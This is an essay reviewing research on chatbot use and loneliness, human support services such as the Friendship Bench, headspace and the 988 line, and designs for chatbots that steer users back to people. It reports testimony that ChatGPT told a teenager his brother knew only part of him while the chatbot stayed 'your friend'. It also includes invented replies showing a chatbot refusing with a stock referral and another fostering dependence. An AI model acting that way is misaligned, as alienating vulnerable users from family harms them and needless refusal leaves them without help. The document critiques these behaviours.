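Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether loneliness or chatbot use changes first. Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year, in a *Psychological Science* study described in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). At each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

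People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more in the next, four months later, and heavier chatbot use also tended to be followed by more isolation. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and similar in size. Folk thought they suggested a feedback loop but did not want to call it a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could be responsible.

When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, they found only one of the two links. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected later. So the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

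*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People with few friends and relatives to confide in, who might be most at risk, were more likely to use the service mainly for companionship. People who used it that way reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves.

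The study covered in Stanford's news article *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* surveyed each person only once, so the researchers could not observe anybody becoming lonelier. The article nevertheless gives the impression that people with few offline ties became lonelier after turning to chatbots. The researchers also found no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship changed the link between having a small network and having low well-being, either by making up for missing friends or by making their absence worse.

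*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed up with Character.AI users about a year after first surveying them, and 439 of the original 1,182 participants responded. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and this accounted for most of the link between engagement and lower well-being. This pattern would be expected if chatbots take up time that people used to spend with friends.

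But the second survey measured engagement, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which caused which. A person whose friends had moved away, for example, would be unhappier and also have more free evenings to spend with a chatbot. The effect was also tiny. For each standard deviation of extra engagement, the loss of time with people accounted for a drop in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations.

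*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025), an Aalto University study, compared the Reddit posts of people who had started using AI companions with those of similar people who had not. Companion users showed more signs of distress in their posts, including more language about loneliness, although they also wrote more about other people. The comparison depends on how well the two groups were matched. A divorce that someone never mentioned on Reddit, for example, could explain both the new companion and the signs of distress.

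Averages may also hide opposite effects in different people. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, the size of a person's social network and signs of compulsive use predicted it much better. The researchers sorted users into seven types, some of whom had gained confidence with other people while others were at risk of withdrawing further. Only about 12% of the reasons users gave for starting involved companionship. Curiosity and entertainment were far more common, so many of these users had no loneliness to relieve.

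### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual experiment by taking chatbots away. The researchers, from Stanford and two other universities, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked access to more than 30 services.

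People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who gave it up for a day, and they were still less lonely two weeks after the block ended. They also had more contact with people in person and felt better supported. Asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% wrote that they had turned to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. Giving up AI made no detectable difference to how long people worked.

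Taking the product away did bring people together here, even though they were offered no club or helpline. This result counts against the argument by critics of restriction that removing a product has no such effect.

But the effect was very small. At 0.10 standard deviations, it would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The later difference was 0.16 standard deviations, but by then almost 30% of participants had left the study. Neither mood nor general well-being improved. More people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group, which can distort a comparison. People in the two-week group could also earn $80 for going without AI, while the others could earn less than $6. Those in the two-week group may also have expected a break from technology to do them good.

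More importantly, most participants were not emotional users. About 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection came up in only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe because it is quicker than phoning his sister can phone her during two weeks without AI, but someone who confides in a chatbot because he has nobody else might spend those weeks alone. The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

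Zhao and colleagues don't recommend giving up AI, since it is useful for so much else. Their trial suggests that people may become slightly lonelier when they use chatbots for errands and small questions that used to involve another person. Rules about companions that claim to have feelings would not affect this kind of use.

### Supplying human contact

In the UBC trial, Sam's poor result supports the worry that companies are selling companionship that doesn't relieve loneliness, and the benefit of texting with a stranger supports critics of restriction who want governments to provide human contact. A ban would address only the first finding. A student who lost access to Sam would probably be no lonelier two weeks later, but she wouldn't become less lonely either unless somebody paired her with another student.

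In 2025, the World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection linked loneliness to about 871,000 deaths a year and called for national policies, more research and better measurement. The figure comes from studies that observe lonely people over time, and illness can cause loneliness as well as result from it, so the figure is a rough guide to how many deaths a successful policy would prevent. The commission was more certain that loneliness is a serious problem than it was about which programmes work.

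A 2025 meta-analysis by Mathias Lasgaard and colleagues pooled results from 280 studies and found that interventions reduce loneliness by a small to moderate amount on average. Such averages tend to overstate the benefit, because studies with weaker designs report larger effects. *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi, Chen and colleagues, 2011) found an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations in randomised trials and about twice that in less rigorous studies.

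Masi and colleagues also found large differences between kinds of programme. Helping people to change habits of thought, such as expecting others to reject them, reduced loneliness by about 0.60 standard deviations, although only a handful of trials had tested it. Giving people more opportunities to meet did very little, so a social event will not necessarily help. The UBC students, by contrast, each had one particular person who expected a message from them every day. Technology has a poor record by comparison. De Freitas and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which robot pets and some other technological remedies did not significantly reduce loneliness.

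Befriending, in which a volunteer or paid caller regularly visits or phones a lonely person, comes closest to what the UBC team did. In a 2021 trial by Kahlon and colleagues, 16 young people with brief training in empathetic conversation phoned clients of a Texas meals charity for four weeks. According to De Freitas and colleagues, the calls lasted around ten minutes, and clients chose to have between two and five a week. Loneliness fell by about half a standard deviation more among those who received calls than among those who didn't.

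At that rate, a caller spends 20 to 50 minutes a week on each person, so ten hours of calls a week would cover 12 to 30 people. This is far more expensive than a chatbot, which can talk to millions at once, but cheap compared with most health care. The trial lasted four weeks and took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a phone call may have meant more than usual. Results for befriending in general are weaker. *Effectiveness of befriending interventions* (Siette, Cassidy and Priebe, 2017) pooled 14 trials and found a small overall benefit to participants but no clear effect on loneliness specifically.

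In social prescribing, a doctor or another professional refers a patient to a link worker, who finds out what the patient would enjoy and helps them join, say, a choir or a gardening group. England has made it part of the National Health Service. *Impact of social prescribing to address loneliness* (Foster et al., 2021) evaluated a British Red Cross service that offered up to 12 weeks of support. About 73% of the people whose loneliness was measured before and after the support felt less lonely, and each pound spent produced an estimated £3.42 of social value.

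Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. More than 10,000 people used the service, but only 2,250 had both scores, and those who dropped out may well be the ones it didn't help. People weren't randomly assigned to the service, so many might have improved without it, as Ash's users might have. The estimate of social value also depends on what price the researchers put on feeling less lonely. A 2017 review by Bickerdike and colleagues found that most evaluations of social prescribing were too small or too poorly designed to show whether it worked.

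Link workers also need local groups to refer people to. A referral achieves little if the choir has closed or there is no evening bus. Charities and councils often pay to run these groups, rather than the health service that makes the referrals.

Randomised trials have shown that some human programmes reduce loneliness for weeks, but they have not shown this for Replika. The programmes' effects are mostly modest, however, and few researchers check whether they last. Nearly all of the programmes are also harder to deliver than an app.

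### People for whom texting a stranger may not work

First-year students are unusually easy to help because they live among thousands of people their own age, most of whom are also looking for friends. Dunn acknowledges that AI companions "could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults".

The Texas trial gives some reason to think that human contact helps isolated people too. The participants were 69 on average, more than half lived alone, and all had at least one chronic health condition. They benefited from talking to callers young enough to be their grandchildren, whom most would never meet. A disabled person who can't easily leave home could receive the same calls. Texting may work better for someone who is deaf or finds speech difficult. The main obstacle for these people may be finding somebody to call or write, and a chatbot has a real advantage wherever nobody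 has volunteered.

Bereaved people are lonely in a different way, since a widower may have many friends and still miss one person. A student's daily texts or a place in a choir might fill some of his time without easing that loss, and there is no reason to expect a chatbot to do better. The trials of texting and Replika can't settle this, because neither focused on grieving people. Someone newly bereaved may also get more from others who have lost someone than from a randomly chosen stranger.

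Social anxiety, a strong fear of being judged by others, makes contact itself difficult. A socially anxious student who had to text a stranger every day might find that it went better than she feared, which is roughly how therapists treat such fears. She might also stop replying after the second day and feel worse. A chatbot lets users practice without risking embarrassment, and some say this has helped them with people. But it could also become a reason never to try contact with people. Masi and colleagues found a large effect from changing how people think about others, which suggests that therapy would help this group more than introductions alone.

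Researchers could find out by repeating the UBC trial with each of these groups. Unlike the original, the new trials would need a chatbot that remembers past conversations, human partners who don't meet in person first, and a follow-up after six months. A fourth group could have both a chatbot and a human partner. If its members kept in touch with their partners as well as participants who had only a human partner, there would be less reason to fear that chatbots displace human contact. If they came to favor the chatbot because it was always available and required nothing from them, that fear would be much better founded than it is now.

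## Making human help easier to reach

A daily text or phone call can ease loneliness, but someone with depression, a violent partner or thoughts of suicide needs more than company. Zimbabwe's Friendship Bench, Australia's headspace centres and the American crisis line 988 all offer help without making people find a therapist first. All three began before ChatGPT, so they weren't designed to compete with it. But users say they like chatbots because they are available at night, cost little or nothing, feel private, and let people talk at length without feeling judged. A human service that lacks these qualities may lose people to chatbots even if its counsellors are very good.

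### A bench outside the clinic

A decade ago Zimbabwe had ten psychiatrists for 13 million people, and its primary care clinics offered no psychological treatment. The Friendship Bench provides this treatment through community health workers the clinics already employ. In *Effect of a Primary Care-Based Psychological Intervention*, Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016) tested it with health workers who were all women, averaged 53 years old and had about ten years of schooling. They trained for nine days and worked from a manual.

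The patient and the health worker sit on a bench in a discreet spot outside the clinic. In the first session, which lasts about an hour, the health worker asks questions until the patient has named her problems and chosen one to work on, which is a problem in her life, such as unemployment, rather than a diagnosis. The two then look for a solution she could realistically carry out and agree on a plan.

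Up to five more sessions follow, each 30 to 45 minutes long, with encouraging text messages or calls in between. If she misses a session, the health worker phones and, if she doesn't answer, may visit her at home. After four sessions she can also join a weekly group led by women who have been through the programme. Members talk about their experiences while crocheting recycled-plastic bags, which they can sell.

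For the trial, researchers randomly assigned 24 clinics in Harare to offer either the Friendship Bench or an improved version of their usual care. The 573 patients all had symptoms of common mental disorders, mainly depression and anxiety. Those at the comparison clinics saw a nurse, who gave them information and brief counselling and could prescribe medication. This made it harder for the Friendship Bench to show a benefit than if the comparison patients had been on a waiting list.

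After six months, 14% of the Friendship Bench group had symptoms of depression, compared with 50% of the comparison group. Both groups had started with an average distress score of about 10.5 on a 14-point scale, which fell to 3.8 in the Friendship Bench group and 8.9 in the comparison group. Six people in the Friendship Bench group had suicidal thoughts at six months, compared with 32 in the comparison group.

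These effects are very large for a few hours of conversation, but there are reasons for some caution. The interviewers who measured the results worked at the clinics, so they could have known from the bench outside whether a clinic offered the talks. About 86% of the patients were women, and the researchers excluded anyone who intended to take their own life. They also can't tell how much of the benefit came from the talks and how much from the group.

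*A guide to selecting psychological interventions*, a review of therapies that non-specialists can deliver, lists a disappointing 2023 trial of the Friendship Bench among Zimbabweans with HIV. After 12 months, the program had done no more for depression or distress than the care it was compared with. Poor attendance can't explain this, because 88% of participants came to all six sessions, compared with only 40% in 2016.

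Training lay people to deliver therapy has more support than the Friendship Bench itself. The same guide lists trials in India, Nepal, Uganda and Kenya in which people who were not mental health specialists reduced depression with other short therapies. *Evaluating implementation research outcomes for a task-sharing mental health intervention*, a systematic review, found strong evidence that the Friendship Bench is acceptable and feasible. But all seven studies it covered took place in Zimbabwe, so they are a limited guide to how people in Chicago or Manchester would respond.

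Friendship Bench sessions may not need to happen on a bench. In a rural pilot described in *The Friendship Bench as a brief psychological intervention with peer support* (Fernando, Brown and colleagues, 2021), village health workers held the sessions in women's homes, which would suit people who can't easily travel.

In a richer place, 5,000 part-time health workers could offer such a programme to roughly a million people a year. That is close to the treatment gap among adults in Illinois. A full course takes four or five hours of a worker's time, so someone who spends 20 hours a week on it could see about 200 people a year. The estimate leaves out supervision, missed appointments and people too ill for six talks to be enough. Still, a state could train 5,000 part-time lay counsellors much faster than it could train therapists.

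### Youth centres without a referral

Teenagers can struggle to get help even where there are plenty of professionals. They may not know whether their problem is serious enough, or may worry about who will find out. Headspace, which the Australian government has funded since 2006, runs more than 150 centres for people aged 12 to 25. *Sixteen years of innovation in youth mental healthcare* (Rickwood, McEachran and colleagues, 2023) explains that young people helped design the centres to remove these obstacles, along with cost and stigma.

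A young person can go to a centre without a doctor's referral. Each centre offers help with mental health, sexual health, drugs and finding work, so being seen there doesn't reveal why she came. The centres are mainly for mild and moderate problems, but staff are supposed to help anyone who turns up find support.

Rickwood and colleagues, some of whom work for headspace, analysed data on 58,233 clients who began care in the year before the COVID-19 pandemic. They report that 71% improved at least moderately in distress, everyday functioning or quality of life.

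That figure makes the service look more effective than it probably is. Distress improved in only about a third of clients, and functioning in a similar share, but a client with three chances to improve will sometimes improve on one by luck. Fewer than half of the clients had scores from at least two occasions, which are needed to measure change. There was also no comparison group, so many clients, like Ash's users, might have improved anyway.

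More careful evaluations found less benefit. One that the government commissioned in 2015 found a small effect. *Study protocol*, a plan for evaluating headspace in Denmark, summarises another from 2022 that adjusted for clients' tendency to arrive at a low point. On a distress scale from 10 to 50, clients who attended two sessions improved by an average of 0.1 points, and those who attended six to nine improved by an average of 2.2. Rickwood and colleagues count a change in one person's score as reliable only if it is at least 7 points.

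Some clients must have improved much more than the average. Those who kept coming may have differed from the others at the start, so the figures don't prove that extra sessions caused the extra improvement. But they fit the suggestion in *Towards a youth mental health paradigm* that headspace's treatments may be too short and not intensive enough, which can happen even when a centre is easy to enter.

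The data also leave out young people who gave up before their care began. A centre that accepts walk-ins can still have a waiting list for its psychologists, and a teenager who has to wait six weeks may well talk to ChatGPT in the meantime. Future evaluations should count the young people who give up, since they are the most likely to turn to a chatbot.

Other countries, including Ireland, Canada and Denmark, have opened similar centres. Evidence on such centres has long been limited. *Key attributes of integrated community-based youth service hubs for mental health*, a 2019 review, found only one outcome evaluation with a comparison group.

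### The 988 crisis line

The US Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which people reach by dialling or texting 988, is open at all hours, including the middle of the night, when a bench or a youth centre is of little use. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit for Congress, describes a network of more than 200 centres whose counsellors answer calls, texts and online chats. The service is free, confidential and open to anyone in emotional distress, not only people thinking of suicide. If no local counsellor answers a call within about two minutes, or a text within five, the system passes it to a national backup centre.

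People contacted the line about 19.1 million times between its launch in July 2022 and September 2025. Calls rose by 87% and texts by 260% over that period, so a growing share of people chose to type, as most do with a chatbot. According to the Partnership to End Addiction, 9% of contacts went unanswered, compared with 30% before the three-digit number existed.

The best evidence on deaths comes from a study in the medical journal *JAMA*. Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and colleagues used earlier trends to estimate how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without 988. AJMC (2026) reports that there were 35,529 deaths by the end of 2024, 11% fewer than the 39,901 they expected. Deaths were 18.2% below the expected number in the states where use of 988 grew most, and 10.6% below in the states where it grew least.

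This pattern is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the line saved 4,400 lives. Deaths fell well below expectations even where use grew least, so something else may have reduced them across the country, or the projection may have been too high. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer of Syracuse University notes that states with high use may also spend more on other kinds of prevention. When Patel's team repeated the analysis without the pandemic years, deaths were still lower than expected.

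NAMI/Ipsos' *Summer 2026 988 Spotlight* (2026), a poll of 2,046 adults for the National Alliance on Mental Illness, included 189 people who had contacted 988 or knew someone who had. Three quarters said the person in crisis got the help they needed, up from 55% in 2023. But only 48% said it was easy to get follow-up care.

### Specialised help that disappeared for 14 months

Until July 2025, young LGBTQ+ people who contacted 988 could press 3 to reach counsellors with special training. Good Morning America reported that these counsellors answered 1,752 contacts a month when the option began and 69,057 in May 2025. The Trump administration then ended the option. Callers could still use the general line, but like Replika's users, they lost a particular source of support through a decision they had no say in.

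Congress later funded 988's option for LGBTQ+ youth, which returned at the end of September 2026. *988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line restored after 14-month gap* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) puts the funding at $33.1 million. In June, *988's LGBTQ+ hotline to relaunch* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the administration was shutting out the group that helped pioneer the idea.

Some young people may not trust the new version. The Advocate's *Trump restores 988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line* (2026) reports that the health department cited "gender ideology extremism" when asked about transgender callers. A transgender teenager who reads that may doubt that whoever answers will be sympathetic, and prefer to ask ChatGPT.

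### What human services can and cannot match

| What draws people to chatbots | What a human service can offer | What it can't easily offer |
|---|---|---|
| Available at night | 988 answers calls, texts and chats at any hour | The same counsellor every night |
| Little or no cost | Free help for the user | Unlimited hours, since someone has to pay the counsellor |
| Privacy | Confidentiality, except in an emergency | A conversation that no other person hears |
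| No judgement | Training, and counsellors with a similar background | Certainty about what the counsellor is thinking |
| No fear of being a burden | A listener whose job is to listen | Long talks every night without keeping others waiting |

The 988 line is free and more private than many people realise. In the NAMI/Ipsos poll, 54% of adults said they would worry about getting a bill they couldn't pay if they contacted it. About half worried that others might find out, and 52% that police might come. Among LGBTQ+ people, 69% worried about the police.

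The fear that counsellors will send police is exaggerated but not baseless. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Older adults face high suicide risk* (2026) explains that counsellors do not automatically send emergency responders, but may have to if someone is in immediate danger. Explaining this rule clearly before a conversation starts might reassure people who are not in immediate danger, but it won't reassure someone who is close to it and wants to talk without responders being sent.

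Chatbots are less private than they feel. A nonprofit crisis line usually has less commercial reason to use or share people's conversations. Human services with strong privacy protections could publicize them more.

The time a chatbot can give is harder for human services to match. About 27 million American adults, or one in ten, use chatbots for emotional support. If each of them contacted 988 once a month, the line would receive about 45 times the 600,000 monthly contacts it was handling in 2025. Many of them want an hour of company rather than help with a crisis. A crisis line that tried to provide that could keep someone in danger waiting, and a considerate caller might hang up to avoid this.

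Befriending schemes meet that need better than a crisis line, because the volunteer expects an ordinary chat. A sensible system would have both, along with something like the Friendship Bench for people whose problems need several sessions.

### Would people put down the chatbot?

Better human services might do little to reduce emotional use of chatbots. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 for *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026), and 35% said they used AI for mental health support at least once in a typical week. The sample came from an online panel, which probably explains part of the high figure. Ueda-Ballmer, who led the study, says in the Maxwell School's *AI is changing how people seek mental health support* that young adults were far more likely to mention AI than the 988 crisis line as a source of support.

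Most people still turn to other people first for help. Nearly 60% of respondents said they usually turn to family, and almost as many said friends. Respondents also viewed human professionals much more favourably than AI. Only the heaviest AI users rated the two about equally, and even they preferred a human for help with suicidal thoughts.

Other results fit poorly with the view that people confide in chatbots because they have nobody else. Respondents with no close friend to confide in were no more likely than others to use AI for their mental health. Those who were seeing a professional had about twice the odds of using it as those who had never seen one, even after the researchers adjusted for symptoms. This doesn't mean that therapy leads to chatbot use, since people who look for help may try several sources at once. But many people with a therapist evidently want a chatbot as well,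 perhaps for support between appointments.

Among AI users who had ever seen a professional, 28% said they went less often since they had started using AI, and 14% said they went more often. Among those still in treatment, 16% said they went less often and 26% more often. These are people's own impressions, and someone who had finished therapy regardless of AI would also report fewer visits. Researchers would need to follow people over time to find out whether using AI leads them to see therapists less often.

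Caroline Figueroa, a doctor who interviews teenagers about AI, describes a 15-year-old who had someone to ask about his health worries but now takes them to ChatGPT (*Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond*, 2026). Without ChatGPT, he said, "I probably would have asked my mom." A new youth centre would do little for him, but he might gain more if his mother knew he was asking ChatGPT.

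### Proposals to provide and pay for human help

Figueroa opposes a complete ban for teenagers. She wants lawmakers to require chatbots to minimise dependence and encourage users to talk to parents, friends, teachers or professionals. She also suggests lessons on the limits of AI as a source of personal support.

In *Synthetic companions, real risks*, an article for the American Institute for Boys and Men, Gill (2025) also opposes age bans because they would block help in moments of need. He notes that school and campus counselling is overstretched and that about a third of boys and young men have no adult man to turn to for help with schoolwork or relationships. Yet his main proposal is to make companies show that their companions support users' social development before more people use them.

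Both articles describe a shortage of human support but mostly propose changes to chatbots. Those changes may be worthwhile, but telling a pupil to see the school counsellor helps only if the counsellor has time. The proposals are recommendations, not legislation, although several state laws already regulate chatbot design.

In an interview with CrisisTalk about a survey of young people, Shums Alikhan recommends teaching them when to turn to a human instead of AI. The interviewer quotes Sydney, a 19-year-old, who said, "In order to help teens, we need teens." Sydney also thought it would help a lot if everyone had one trusted person to talk to.

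Schools could adapt the Friendship Bench. An older pupil or a member of staff could learn to help with everyday problems, such as a falling-out with friends, and pass anything serious to a professional, as Zimbabwe's health workers do. This would cost much less than hiring enough counsellors to see every pupil who needs to talk. But teenagers gossip, and a pupil might trust a chatbot more than someone in the year above. A school would need to test the idea before relying on it.

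New York has already enacted one way for chatbot companies to pay for human help. Penalties under its 2025 reminder law go to a suicide prevention fund. But fines are an unreliable source of income because they come in only when companies break the law, so counsellors can't rely on them for long-term work.

A levy would provide steadier funding. Some states already help pay for 988 with a small fee on phone bills, and they could charge chatbot companies in a similar way. Roughly 130 million American adults use chatbots, so charging ten cents a month for each would raise about $157 million a year. By comparison, the federal government awarded the organisation that runs the 988 network $636 million over five years, or about $127 million a year, according to GAO figures.

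Companies would probably pass the charge on to customers, and a legislature could use the money to replace existing funding instead of adding to it. A state that depends on the revenue might also become less willing to discourage chatbot use, as can happen with gambling taxes. A charge on all chatbots would be simpler than one on emotional conversations, because companies would not have to monitor what people talk about.

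Public money is the other option. Congress funded the return of the LGBTQ+ youth line in response to its closure, not to chatbots. In the NAMI/Ipsos poll, 87% of adults supported federal funding for 988 and the same share supported state funding, but only 54% called it a high priority. Scientific American reports that most states still have no permanent source of money for their crisis centres.

### Should restriction come first?

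A defender of restriction could accept all of this and say that it will take too long to help a child whose chatbot is encouraging self-harm this winter. Headspace opened its first ten youth centres in 2007 and needed about 16 years to pass 150. But New York's law on chatbot features will take effect nine weeks after the governor signed it.

For dangers like that, the argument is right. A state can immediately forbid a chatbot that sends children sexual messages, because nobody needs an alternative to it. The argument is weaker when the main objection to a chatbot is that it comforts people, because people have the least other support in the years before human help arrives. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief that itself calls for urgent regulation, reports that about 37% of British adults have used chatbots for mental health support, often because of long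 waits for care. Taking away a chatbot that isn't harming them makes the wait harder.

Some human help can be provided quickly. Zimbabwe's health workers trained for nine days. The 988 line already exists, but only 29% of Americans say they are familiar with it, and 85% would support printing the number on school identity cards. A legislature that restricts chatbots could fund the cards and some extra text counsellors in the same bill. It could also set a date to review the restriction and check by then whether people who lost access to a chatbot can get an appointment.

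## Chatbots designed to lead users back to people

Someone who would never look up a crisis line may already be telling ChatGPT what is wrong. The chatbot could then help them contact another person. Some researchers call such a chatbot a bridge, because it gives some support itself and is designed to make human contact more likely afterwards.

Critics of restriction complain that a ban doesn't make human help easier to find. Chatbots designed to lead users back to people are meant to do that without first taking the chatbot away. But most of these designs are only proposals, and the best experiments tested parts of the idea on people who weren't using a chatbot for comfort.

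### How a chatbot can act as a bridge

The simplest method is for the chatbot to suggest someone the user could talk to. A specific question such as "Have you told your sister?" is harder to ignore than "Talk to someone you trust." Shi and colleagues want regulators to require chatbots to regularly prompt users to share their worries with a friend, relative or professional. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) goes further and sketches a screen where the user writes the message to a friend on the spot.

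A chatbot can also help someone rehearse a hard conversation by playing a boss, a parent or a new classmate. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' design, a label marks the roleplay as practice and an exit button stays on the screen. Afterwards the chatbot asks what the user learned and how they might use it. The danger is that practice becomes comfortable enough to replace the real conversation.

If a chatbot only gives out a phone number, the user still has to make the call and tell the whole story again. A fuller handover would connect them to a counsellor in the same window and, with their permission, pass on a short summary. This depends on services such as crisis lines having enough staff for a counsellor to be free at that moment. With trusted-contact alerts, the user names a friend or relative in advance, and the company notifies that person if a conversation suggests serious danger.

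Two other methods make the chatbot less absorbing. A company can limit what the chatbot remembers or how much affection it simulates, so that it competes less with people. The company can also make leaving easier by having the chatbot suggest a stopping point, save the conversation and say goodbye without pleading with the user to stay.

### One message, three replies

In an invented case, Daniel, who is 34, moved to a new city for work four months ago. At 11 p.m. on a Sunday he tells a chatbot that he hasn't had a real conversation all weekend and feels pathetic. He is in no danger. Earlier he mentioned a sister, Ruth, whom he used to phone every week.

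A chatbot that refuses might tell Daniel that it can't discuss emotional problems and that he should contact a mental health professional. He has admitted something embarrassing and received a stock reply. He doesn't need a psychiatrist, and he couldn't reach one at that hour anyway. He will probably close the app or open a different one.

A chatbot that offers endless comfort might write, "You're not pathetic. I love our talks, and I'm always here." He feels better, they chat until one in the morning, and he would probably rate the conversation highly. But neither of them mentions Ruth, and the following Sunday is much the same. Such comfort can also turn people against their families. In testimony that Shi and colleagues quote, Adam Raine's family told the US Senate that ChatGPT had told Adam his brother knew only the side Adam chose to show, while it had seen everything and was "still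 your friend".

A chatbot designed as a bridge could also start with sympathy, saying that the weekend sounds long and that when people move, they often lose the friends they used to see without planning to. Then it asks whether Daniel still phones Ruth. He answers that she has two small children and he doesn't want to bother her. The chatbot asks how he would feel if she had sent him the same message, and he admits he'd be glad to hear from her. With its help he writes, "Rough week here. Could I call you on Tuesday?" He is nervous about what to say when she asks what's wrong, so they practise for a few minutes. The chatbot then suggests stopping for the night.

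If Daniel had said that he and Ruth no longer speak, the chatbot should have dropped the subject. It could have asked about a colleague or an old friend, or just talked with him for a while. A chatbot that keeps pushing a user toward someone after a clear no is, in effect, politely refusing to help.

### The CARE framework

Namvarpour and colleagues, whose study of teenagers' Reddit posts described how some became dependent on Character.AI, turned their findings into a set of design principles. Namvarpour and colleagues call it CARE:

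- **Comprehensive needs:** designers should expect people to bring loneliness, grief and family trouble to a product sold as entertainment, and should test it with teenagers and mental health experts before release.
- **Attachment-awareness:** designers should not assume that a user has loving parents, supportive friends or access to care, and the chatbot should not brush off an attempt at closeness with a standard message.
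- **Respectful empathy:** the chatbot should be supportive without pretending to be human. It might point out that a user kept working on a hard assignment, which shows persistence, instead of declaring how proud it feels.
- **Ease of exit:** conversations should have natural stopping points, and users should be able to set their own limits, see how long they have spent and get support from other people their age.

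Much of the reply to Daniel follows these principles. The third principle also shows that a chatbot can be kind without claiming feelings. Companies will need to work out how to do this before New York's law on minors takes effect.

The researchers have proposed this framework but have not tested a chatbot built on it. Parts of it may also conflict with other safeguards. Namvarpour and colleagues cite a study in which users felt valued when a chatbot remembered an earlier health complaint and asked about it. Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap memory between emotional conversations because memory speeds up attachment. But a chatbot designed to lead users back to people needs some memory to ask Daniel next week whether he called Ruth. New York's limit on memory would forbid that follow-up question to a minor. One compromise would be to let users save a plan, such as "call Ruth on Tuesday",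 and delete the rest.

The researchers also suggest working encouragement to reconnect with offline life into casual conversation, because teenagers dislike being told what to do. This may work better than a pop-up, but a teenager who discovers that the chatbot has been steering her without telling her could reasonably feel manipulated. The company could avoid that by explaining at the start that the chatbot will sometimes suggest talking to people.

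### Designing an ending

Helping someone leave a chatbot for good is harder than ending one evening's chat. Poonsiriwong and colleagues collected 307,717 Reddit posts about chatbots and closely read about 800 of them that dealt with losing or leaving a companion. People who thought a change could be reversed often got stuck trying to undo it. One person kept loading old conversations into a new chat, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". People who had chosen to leave seemed more able to move on, even when leaving hurt.

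The researchers derived four principles from these posts and from the psychology of grief:

1. **Closure:** an ending should be clear and, where possible, the user's own choice.
2. **Restoration:** the design should make room for mourning but also direct attention to the rest of the person's life.
3. **Practice:** roleplay should prepare people for human relationships and not imitate one.
4. **Relatedness:** the chatbot should encourage contact with particular people, so that the user doesn't simply move to the next companion.

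In the sample screens, the companion is a small cloud, chosen because clouds form and disperse. After a user has, for example, contacted a friend despite feeling anxious, the app invites them to consider ending their connection with the cloud. In another version, the cloud raises the subject itself and tells the user that the skills they practised "leave with you, not with me".

By these standards OpenAI handled GPT-4o badly, because bringing the model back after the first withdrawal gave users good reason to think no ending was final. The researchers recommend running old and new models side by side for a while and letting users download their conversations. A download could comfort someone who wants a keepsake, but it would also make it easier to rebuild the companion elsewhere and get stuck in the same way.

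Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the screens on users. The observation behind the first principle is also weaker than it looks, because people who decide to leave are probably readier to do so than people whose companion disappears. A graceful farewell might not make the second group feel like the first. Some could feel rejected when a cloud suggests that it is time to part.

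*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes a gentler ending than death for the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet from the 1990s. Children were upset when neglected Tamagotchis died, but some well-tended ones grew up, found a partner and left home. A similar ending for an AI companion might spare a user some guilt about abandoning it, though it would also encourage the belief that the companion has a life of its own.

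### How much warmth is too much?

If simulated affection draws people away from others, reducing it slightly may not help, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues shows. The model had five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unaltered) to +1 (intensely relationship-seeking). Some participants talked to it for a month, and another 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

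Attachment peaked at a warmth level of +0.5, as did engagement, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting an AI's company in future. At +1, where the model most emphasised its supposed feelings and experiences, people liked it less and became less attached than at +0.5. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the unease that almost-human robots cause.

Each week, the researchers asked participants how sad they felt when the conversations ended. People who used the warm versions rated their sadness 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who used the cold ones, and their ratings of how well they felt understood were 10 points higher. Sadness rose over the month, mostly in the final week, while the feeling of being understood declined. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once, but the researchers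 had not assigned people to the two groups at random.

People became most attached at a moderate setting on this scale, though such a setting sounds like a sensible compromise. The typical model released in 2025 would sit at about +0.28, so a company that made it slightly warmer would move it towards that peak. A company that toned down a gushing companion might do the same.

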